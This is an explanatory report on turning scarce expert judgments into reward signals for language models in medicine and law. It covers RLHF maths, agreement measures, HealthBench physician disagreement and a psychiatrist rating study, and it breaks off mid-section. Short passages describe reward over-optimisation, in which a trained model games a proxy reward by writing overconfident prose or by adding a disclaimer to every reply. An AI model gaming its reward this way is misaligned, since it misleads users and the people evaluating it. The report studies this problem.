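# Turning scarce expert judgment into reward signals in medicine, law and security

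## How expert judgments become a reward, and why they are scarce

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it further on judgments of which answers are good. Almost anyone can judge answers to everyday questions, but few people can do so in medicine, law and computer security. Those experts' time is expensive, and they often disagree with one another. Developers have therefore looked for ways to get more use out of a small number of expert judgments. The method they choose helps determine whether the trained model reflects a disagreement between, for example, two cardiologists.

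A reward signal is a number that rates a model's answer during training. The best-known way to get one from human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, often on demonstrations (example answers written by people). They then collect preference labels, which record which of two answers a person judged better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

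### From preference labels to a reward

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. People never supply that number. They supply comparisons, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers A:

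```
P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))
```

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises a loss, which adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the answer the person chose.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever. Answer A recommends fluids and rest and lists warning signs. Answer B recommends the emergency department. Three doctors compare them and two prefer A. If P is the probability that A wins, the total loss is −2 log P − log(1 − P), which is smallest at P = 2/3. The formula gives 2/3 when A's score is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the general result that training moves the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human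 labels. A real reward model shares its weights across thousands of comparisons, so it will rarely land on 0.69 for one pair.

The third doctor may have misread the temperature or assumed the child was a newborn, for whom any fever is an emergency. Or she may think a chatbot should never advise parents to stay at home with a sick child whom nobody has examined. The fitted gap is 0.69 in each case, because a preference label doesn't record the doctor's reasons. The gap also depends on who is on the panel. If a colleague who shares the third doctor's view replaced one of the two doctors in the majority, the gap would become −0.69, with B ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of reward learning as a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule nobody openly chose for weighing people's preferences against each other.

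Some developers take a majority vote first and keep one label per pair, which discards even the 2/3 proportion. With a single label for A, the loss keeps falling however large the score gap becomes, so only the shared weights and a short training run limit the gap.

The final step of RLHF can erase a split even when the reward model has captured it. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is the average over questions x and answers y of

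```
r(x, y) - λ · log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )
```

π is the model in training, π0 is the model it started from, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π0. The model that maximises this quantity gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the fever question, a reward gap of ln 2 therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by 2 to the power 1/λ. At λ = 1, a model that began with even odds would give A two times in three, matching the split among the doctors. At λ = 0.1, the factor is 1,024 and the model would almost never give B. Actual training runs stop short of this optimum but move in the same direction, so a modest majority among experts can become near-uniform behaviour in the model.

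Lambert also points out that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score is therefore no evidence that an answer is safe, because one answer in a pair is still preferred even if both contain a dangerous dose.

### Why specialist labels are scarce

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent account of what expert comparison takes. It tests AI models on tasks based on real work in 44 occupations. The professionals recruited to create the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. For the part of the test that OpenAI published, professionals in the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour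 on average. The pieces were long and had reference files attached, so comparing short chatbot answers would take less time, but comparing legal memos or security reports might not.

Pay reflects the shortage. Recruiters advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts the general rate for specialists at $100 an hour or more. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones for preference data. At $100 an hour, and ignoring the vendor's share, that sum buys 5,000 hours, or fewer than 5,000 comparisons at GDPval's pace. Detecting disagreement requires more than one expert to read each pair, and with three the total falls below 1,700.

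Expert judgments can be hard to get even for buyers who can afford them. Lambert reports that data vendors are short of people and that buyers must book work in high-demand fields weeks ahead. Confidentiality narrows the supply further, since the most instructive cases are often in patient records, privileged lawyer-client correspondence, or reports of unfixed software flaws. GDPval excludes tasks that require access to personally identifiable information.

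Several methods aim to reduce the number of preference labels needed from experts. Experts can write demonstrations instead of comparing answers. Demonstrations stay useful longer because a well-written one can teach any model, while preference labels work best on answers from the model currently in training. Another method, model merging, averages the weights of two models that started from the same base model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) used it in *DogeRM* to combine a general reward model with specialist language models because preference labels from domain experts are costly to collect.

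A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. An AI grader, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person, can apply the same rubric thousands of times. Sometimes it also uses a reference answer, which is an expert or official answer that serves as the standard of comparison. Developers can also tune an AI grader on a small set of expert scores to bring its scores closer to the experts'.

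Structured expert judgment originated in risk analysis, where decision-makers often need numbers that only specialists can estimate. The organisers ask each expert seed questions, which come from the expert's field and have answers the organisers know or will learn. They then give each expert a performance weight based on their score, as in Roger Cooke's classical model, instead of taking the simpler approach of weighting everyone equally.

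### Measuring how far experts agree

Any of these methods needs a way to measure inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same judgment. One measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two raters agree. In GDPval, human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and the experimental AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

Such percentages mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Imagine two doctors who each mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

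| | Doctor 2: safe | Doctor 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: safe | 91 | 4 |
| Doctor 1: unsafe | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 answers. But each calls 95% of the answers safe, so two people marking at random at those rates would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
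```

Here that is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The low figure reflects how rarely the doctors agreed on which answers were unsafe, which is what a safety team would care about. Of the nine answers that at least one doctor called unsafe, both doctors called only one unsafe.

Published figures show the same effect at other levels. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, had three language models sort grading criteria by type. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was only 0.43. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, an AI grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, against 57.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.911. When nearly every answer falls into one category, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero, so it is best read alongside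 the raw counts.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and on a five-point scale it can count a split between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Alpha falls below 0 when raters disagree more than chance would produce, for instance because one stays near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which used three psychiatrists as raters, follows the convention that an alpha of 0.80 is good and that data with an alpha below 0.67 cannot support conclusions.

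The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or leftover noise. Jafari and colleagues use a convention in which an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. It matters whether a study reports the ICC for a single rater or for the average of a panel, because averaging raises the figure. A single-rater ICC of 0.25 becomes 0.50 for the average of three raters and 0.77 for the average of ten, even though the individual raters agree no better than before.

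### Why experts disagree

Error, missing information and principled disagreement all lower agreement statistics, so a kappa of 0.16 between two doctors could come from fatigue or from training in different schools of medicine. A remedy for one of these causes can do nothing for another, or make matters worse.

Error includes slips, fatigue, gaps in knowledge and habitual leniency. Borgohain and Mariathas use a scheme from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors that separates three kinds of noise. Level noise is a steady difference between raters, as when one doctor marks everything a little higher. Pattern noise is a rater's particular reaction to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person from day to day, and it can be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis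 only 53% of the time. Averaging reduces independent errors, since the average of three raters has a third of the error variance of one, but it doesn't reduce errors that raters share. If most of a panel learned the same outdated guideline, the lone dissenter is right, and adding more votes will only increase the majority against her. Seed questions can help by showing who tends to be right.

Missing information splits people who would agree if they knew the same facts. A security analyst who assumes that a vulnerable machine faces the internet will rate a flaw as more serious than a colleague who assumes that it sits on a closed network. A larger panel will show the range of guesses but won't settle which is right. The remedy is to supply the missing fact or, where real users also leave it out, to reward answers that ask for it. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by physicians,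 the physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% of cases where they saw no uncertainty, though this distinction explained only about 3% of the variation.

Principled disagreement occurs when competent experts judge by different professional standards or values. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only when a chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional, while another considered it enough for the chatbot to suggest seeking professional help. More facts would not settle this disagreement. Averaging their scores produces a standard that neither holds, and seed questions cannot be used to rank the psychiatrists because there is no known answer to score them against. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping such views separate by having experts declare their clinical framework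 before they start rating, so that each score can be linked to a standard. Somebody accountable can then choose a standard for a given product, or send contested cases to a person.

Experts can usually find a principle to defend a mistake, so a developer who treats every disagreement as principled will preserve a good deal of error. Experiments can separate the sources of disagreement to some extent. If a rater judges the same case again some weeks later, occasion noise will show up as a changed verdict. If raters disagreed because they made different assumptions about a missing fact, they should agree once they are given it. A disagreement that survives both checks is a good candidate for a principled one if it follows a rule that the expert can state and applies to other cases. Pattern noise is harder to classify, because a rater's consistent reaction to a certain kind of patient may be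 a bias or a standard she has never put into words.

### What sound oversight requires

This report compares the methods by oversight quality. A reward signal provides good oversight if it ranks answers correctly where the truth can be checked, shows real disagreement where it can't, and remains reliable when a model is trained to maximize it.

Specialist fields have more checkable facts than the disagreements suggest, such as whether a drug dose is within the safe range, whether a cited court case exists, and whether an attack on a piece of software runs. The natural measure of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs of answers not used in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. Across all the pairs where a reward model gives the first answer a two-thirds chance of winning, that answer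 should win about two-thirds of the time.

Calibration only partly shows whether experts disagree. A reward model may put the fever answers at 2/3 because doctors are divided, or because it has seen too few similar cases. More labels would resolve only the lack of data. To meet this part of the standard, a method has to distinguish questions that experts dispute from questions it lacks data on. Ideally, it also records the standard each side of a dispute applies.

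Many reward signals that do well on a fixed set of answers fail once training begins. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what people want, which makes it prone to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels will score confident prose highly, and a model trained against it will produce more confident prose, even where a careful doctor would hedge. The original test set may contain few such answers, so accuracy on it does little to reveal the problem. The direct check is to train the model and then have experts who supplied none of the labels judge its answers.

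All this has to be weighed against the expert time it takes, which is better measured in hours than in labels because the methods use it so differently. Demonstrations take hours of writing, rubrics take hours of drafting and argument over criteria, and seed questions need someone to find cases with reliable answers. Even model merging, which appears to need almost no expert time, needs some. Lin and colleagues used a small validation set from the target field to decide how much weight to give the specialist model, and a hospital that wanted to know whether it could trust a merged reward model would have to ask doctors.

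## How far doctors disagree when they grade AI answers

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well AI models answer health questions. It built the test with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Together they produced 5,000 realistic conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, and doctors wrote a rubric for each one. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical benchmark.

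Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. In examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

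Points earned on some criteria can offset a penalty. A rubric on the missed warfarin dose might have three positive criteria, worth 10, 7 and 5 points, plus the 8-point penalty for recommending a double dose. An answer that meets all three criteria but recommends the double dose would score 14 out of 22, or 0.64. A safe answer that misses the 10-point criterion would score 12 out of 22, or 0.55. Doctors who agreed on every yes-or-no verdict could still object to ranking the double-dose answer higher, because the point values reflect a judgment about what matters most.

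OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts and found a macro-F1 of 0.709. F1 measures agreement on one verdict, such as "met", and falls if the grader misses cases that physicians marked as met or marks extra ones. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

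Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, which required 41,180 separate verdicts. Their own coders had no clinical expertise, so they used GPT-4.1 as the grader. To test it, they repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.681 for agreement with one another.

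By these figures, GPT-4.1 is a fair substitute for one more physician. But when two physicians disagree on a case, its grade has to match one of theirs, and macro-F1 doesn't measure whether its grades consistently match those of the same kind of doctor.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers themselves. In tests with models from September 2024, physicians could improve a model's answer by editing it, while physicians working without a model scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians. The Decoder gives no score for physicians who edited the newer answers, so it is unclear from its account whether they could still have improved them. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat replies, which may favour the models.

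More recent comparisons had similar results. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. OpenAI's physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and their feedback becomes rubrics. Agreement among doctors matters more as they spend less of their time writing answers and more of it judging them.

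### What adjudication adds

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses real conversations between clinicians and AI models. At least three physicians adjudicated each example over three phases of review, according to OpenMFM's review slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on this test, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access.

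Extra reviewers catch mistakes and fill gaps in one another's knowledge. They help less with principled disagreement, because the process has to produce a single rubric. If two physicians want every patient of a certain kind referred to a specialist and a third considers that overcautious, the rubric will either require the referral or not. Readers can't tell from the resulting score that the physicians disagreed.

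By late 2026, a harder test was needed to tell current models apart. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, ran eight of them on the original HealthBench and found that their scores barely differed, using a cut-off of a 4-point standard deviation on a 100-point scale. When scores are that close, a few contested criteria can change the models' ranking. InclusionMed kept HealthBench Professional, on which the ten leading models' scores still vary widely.

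### Where the disagreement lies

OpenAI published the individual verdicts from its check of the grader, with the physicians' names removed. In February 2026 Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Two physicians who each marked a random 77% of cases as met would agree 65% of the time by chance. If every case had exactly two graders, the observed 77.5% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.36, well short of what most researchers would accept for a consequential judgment. The verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that OpenAI had validated with physicians, and none of the thousands that were each written for a single conversation.

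To find the sources of this variation, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that treats each verdict as a sum:

```
verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder
```

The verdict is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The physician effect is how much more often than average a doctor answers "met", and the criterion effect is how much easier than average a criterion is to meet. The model estimates how much each part varies:

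| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of the variance for physicians is about 0.07, so a typical doctor's rate of "met" verdicts is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. This difference is noticeable but small compared with everything else that affects a verdict. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

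The 2.4% reflects only differences in how lenient physicians are overall. A doctor who is strict about emergencies and lenient about tone may mark criteria as "met" about as often as her colleagues do, so her physician effect would be close to zero even though her standards differ from theirs. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a version of the model in which each physician could be strict or lenient on particular criteria. Half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion then moved to this new term, which suggests that physicians' differences on particular criteria account for about 8% of the total variation.

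Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remainder to physicians' reactions to particular cases and their day-to-day inconsistency. But their model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality that physicians agreed on. The size of these differences can be roughly estimated from how often physicians disagreed. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the criterion's share as well leaves a little over 20% for differences between answers that physicians agreed on.

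Borgohain and Mariathas found almost nothing that predicted which cases doctors would split on. Which criterion was being graded explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and none of the 26 medical specialties differed clearly from any other. They also trained simple models to pick out split cases and measured them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen split case above a randomly chosen unanimous one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model using features such as answer length and criterion wording scored 0.58, and one using a numerical summary of the full text scored 0.485.

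This makes it less likely that a reward model will learn where doctors disagree. A reward model is far larger than these simple predictors and might detect more, but it would have only the same text as input. Disagreement can be easier to predict on narrower tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of diabetic eye disease in which a model predicted expert disagreement from retinal images with an AUC of 0.78.

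### Missing context and medical ambiguity

Missing information was one of the few things that made a clear difference to how often doctors disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement rates across 8,526 cases that physicians had separately labelled as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, as involving only genuine medical ambiguity, or as having neither problem.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or unclear phrasing and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). On cases with only medical ambiguity they disagreed 13.4% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) relative to cases with no uncertainty. That interval is compatible with a modest effect of medical ambiguity, but not with a doubling of the odds.

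Doctors agree as well on ambiguous medicine as on clear-cut medicine. One likely reason is that they were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can agree that a good answer should admit that the evidence is divided. The split rates by topic fit this explanation, as physicians split least (19.2%) on criteria about whether an answer expressed uncertainty properly and most (30.0%) on criteria about whether it sought the context it needed.

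The comparison was not randomized, so vague questions may differ from clear ones in ways other than missing context. Adding the missing facts to a random half of the vague questions would be a better test.

The number of graders is a more serious limit. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so almost every split is one against one and doesn't show what most physicians would have decided. A split rate of 22.5% is consistent with very different levels of disagreement. Two physicians picked at random would split about that often if 87% of physicians would give the same verdict on each case, or if physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%. Occasional grading mistakes could explain the first pattern, but the second would mean that physicians were deeply divided over nearly half the cases.

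No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate a doctor's consistent reaction to a case from a passing lapse. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest lapses might account for 20–40% of the remainder, but they base this on pathologists rereading biopsies, which is quite a different task.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

On HealthBench Professional, the ten leading models in *InclusionMed* had a median score of 49.4 in psychiatry, the lowest median of six specialties, with individual scores from 23.0 to 70.2. Scoring answers this way assumes that a rubric can settle what a good answer is, and Jafari and colleagues tested whether psychiatrists agree on that.

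GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts written in the voice of people with mental health problems. The prompts varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written them. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

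Agreement was poor on every scale. The table gives the ICC for a single rater, followed by each psychiatrist's average score. The written instructions define 5 as the best score on all the scales.

| Scale | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
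| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even the average of all three raters' scores had an ICC of only 0.223 on boundaries and 0.556 on active listening. These low values may partly come from the answers rather than the raters, because even careful raters get a low ICC when the answers are very similar. Most scores on the harm scales were near the top, which left little room for real differences to show. But that can't explain the 1.69-point gap between Raters A and C on boundaries.

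The gap came from a consistent difference in standards. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on boundaries. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Rater C is the psychiatrist from the earlier example who required the chatbot to state that it was an AI, and Rater A is the one who didn't.

Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement by subject, using the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44 on this measure, and ratings of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations averaged 0.602, those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts 0.598, and those on self-harm 0.566. Answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest figure, 0.461. The paper's text describes suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although the figure for hallucinations is slightly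 higher.

The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.137, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256, so it is probably real but could be small. Answers about suicide and self-harm made up a fifth of the total but seven of the ten on which the psychiatrists disagreed most. A safety team would want expert labels for these answers.

Disagreement also depended on which model had written the answer. Raters disagreed most on boundaries when grading GPT-5's answers and most on empathy when grading Grok-4's. A developer who measures agreement on one model's answers can't assume the figure will hold for the next model, or even for the same model during training, because training changes the answers that a reward model has to score.

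### Three clinical outlooks

After the rating, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A put safety first and generally passed answers that avoided active harm, even if they offered little help. Rater B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances, and thought a chatbot should be open with users that it lacks information about how isolated they are and what care is available to them.

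The scores offer some independent support for the raters' explanations, which is useful because people interviewed afterwards can make their judgments sound more principled than they were. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, as one might expect from someone who judged both by their effect on the user. Rater C's had a correlation of 0.05, which suggests that Rater C judged the two separately.

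The harm scores fit less well with Jafari and colleagues' description of Rater C as uniformly strict. Rater C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, and they take this to mean that Rater C saw the most potential for harm. But the instructions define 5 as no foreseeable harm. If Rater C followed them, Rater C thought the answers were safer than the other two raters did but still found them lacking in empathy and openness, which is also a coherent position.

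### What averaging does to an outlook

Jafari and colleagues' objection to averaging, that it produces a standard nobody holds, is easiest to see with invented ratings. Suppose three psychiatrists with outlooks like those of Raters A, B and C rate four replies to a person who has written that life feels hopeless:

| Reply | Safety first | Engagement | Context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line and ends the chat | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 |
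| Keeps talking warmly and mentions no crisis line | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.3 |
| States that it is an AI and asks who is nearby to help | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Gives a crisis line, a kind sentence and a short disclaimer | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

The mixed reply has the highest average, although every psychiatrist prefers another reply to it. The other three replies all average 3.3, so a reward model trained on the averages would score ending the chat and continuing it equally. The safety-first and engagement psychiatrists would both disagree with that, for opposite reasons.

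The mixed reply could be defended as a reasonable compromise, since two of the three rate it 4 and a hospital committee might well choose it after a discussion. But the committee would know it was making a choice and could be asked to justify it. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice for this reason. Strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other source of support, while loose ones may encourage people to depend on a chatbot when they need a doctor. Averaging trades one group's risk against the other's without anyone having considered how to do so.

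Averaging can also unintentionally change an expert's influence, even when no rater's standards change. Reward models learn from differences between scores, and Rater C gave the same score on boundaries to 92% of the answers. Among those answers, Rater C's ratings lower every average by the same amount, so Raters A and B alone decide the order. The remaining 28 answers received about 3.6 from Rater C on average. If a model in training gets that higher score by stating that it is an AI, the average of the three will rise by about half a point, provided the others don't mark the answer down. The model may then add the statement to every reply, and Rater C's standard, which previously had almost no influence, would shape every conversation.

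For a product with a single purpose, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook suits that purpose, so a crisis line might favour those who put safety first. They concede that this fails for a general chatbot, because there is no way to know in advance whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Methods that keep conflicting labels, instead of combining them into one number, still require a choice between the experts' views when the model has to reply.

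### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Among the psychiatrists, the rater's identity made a large difference. The contrast looks larger than it is because the headline figures measure different things. An ICC of 0.087 indicates poor agreement, because very little of the variation came from the answers. The 2.4% is the share of variation that came from differences in physicians' general leniency, so a low figure means that they were about equally lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas blur this distinction when they compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 that clinicians reached on rating scales in another medical test, MedHELM.

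The studies show fairly similar levels of agreement. The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269, and the rough kappa for HealthBench is 0.36. The studies differ more in how much of the disagreement can be traced to particular graders. On the boundaries scale, differences between the psychiatrists' average scores account for around half of all the variation, as roughly estimated from the published scores.

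The form of the question probably explains much of this. A five-point scale for boundaries leaves each rater to decide what good boundaries are, while a yes-or-no criterion can settle that in advance. If the criterion were "states that it is an AI", Raters A and C would give the same verdict on nearly every answer. They would still disagree about whether the rubric should contain that criterion and how many points it should carry, and those decisions affect any medical model trained on the rubric. Such disagreements can't show up in the HealthBench verdicts, because physicians judged only whether an answer met an existing criterion.

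Panel size also affects estimates of how much doctors differ in general. One unusually strict doctor hardly changes the estimate in a panel of 186 but can dominate it in a panel of three. Three raters are too few to show whether Rater C's view is common or rare in psychiatry.

The subject may also contribute to the disagreement, since psychiatrists rarely have a laboratory test to settle it. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." But no specialty stood out in the HealthBench data, so they offer little support for treating psychiatry as a special case. Agreement can be poor in other specialties too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed with a reference diagnosis on only 48% of borderline breast biopsies.

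An experiment that neither study ran could separate these explanations. A large group of psychiatrists and other doctors could grade the same answers twice, once on broad scales and once against yes-or-no criteria. If both the psychiatrists and the other doctors disagreed less among themselves when using the criteria, the form of the question would be the main cause. The doctors could then assign points to the criteria themselves, which would show whether their different outlooks still led them to disagree, but about how much each criterion should count.

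### What three raters can prove

The study's sample of three psychiatrists is very small, and all three trained in the United States. Each outlook in the study belongs to a single person, so the study can't separate a school of thought from an individual's habits. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present their result as an existence proof. They show that in at least one carefully prepared setting, certified experts with shared instructions disagreed so much that averaging their scores gave an unreliable standard, but they don't estimate how often psychiatrists disagree.

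One example is enough to show that a developer cannot assume qualified doctors with a rubric will produce usable labels, and has to measure agreement each time. It does not establish the paper's further claim that larger panels cannot resolve the disagreement. A panel of fifty psychiatrists might split evenly, or nearly all of them might side with Rater A on boundaries, in which case a developer could reasonably treat Rater C's view as a minority position. Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels before anyone draws broader conclusions.

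They also doubt that more discussion would have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists had already practised together, and that longer sessions might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment. Adjudication would have required someone to give up a defensible clinical view, and it assumes that a correct answer exists. This argument is persuasive for boundaries, where the raters could state their rules and the rules conflicted, but less so for suicide and self-harm, where the raters also lacked information. Rater B described having to picture the person who would receive each answer, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

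Gaps like that more than doubled the odds of doctors disagreeing in HealthBench, so some of the psychiatrists' disagreement on the most dangerous cases may come from imagining different patients. Having all three rate the answers again, with the same age, history and living situation given for each patient, would show how much disagreement remains.

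## Expert-written answers as a source of reward, tested on legal tasks

The psychiatrists graded answers that chatbots had written. Experts can also write the answers themselves. Developers can then train a model to imitate those answers, infer a reward from them, or show them to a grader. Law is a good place to test these methods because any lawyer could look up the answers to some legal questions, while judges disagree about others.

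### Imitation

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict an expert's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity to maximise as the average, over expert answers, of

```
(1/T) · Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t-1))
```

As before, x is the question and π is the model in training. T is the number of tokens in the answer and y_t is the token at position t. All tokens have the same weight, so if a lawyer's 200-token letter tells a client she has three months to appeal, the word "three" is one term in 200, although it matters most to her.

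A model trained by imitation learns only from what experts wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words, and if it makes an early mistake, its training data may include no example of an expert recovering from a similar one. Imitation can also teach the look of legal reasoning without the substance. *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, first trains a model to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote. This teaches a stable format but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning has a basis in law, so a second stage trains the model with a reward.

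Imitation preserves disagreement among experts, but not in a useful form. If two of three lawyers advise a client to settle and the third advises going to trial, the model that best predicts their letters will recommend settling two-thirds of the time. Each client in that position then gets one confident letter, with its recommendation picked at random.

### Inferring a reward from the expert's answers

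Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that scores the expert's answers above the model's own. It needs no preference labels, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as noisy and costly to collect. In the notation used earlier, the objective is

```
max over r, min over π:  E[ r(x, expert's answer) ] - E[ r(x, model's answer) ]
```

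where E is an average over questions and answers. The reward r changes to widen the gap between the two averages, and the model π changes to close it. Training alternates between them:

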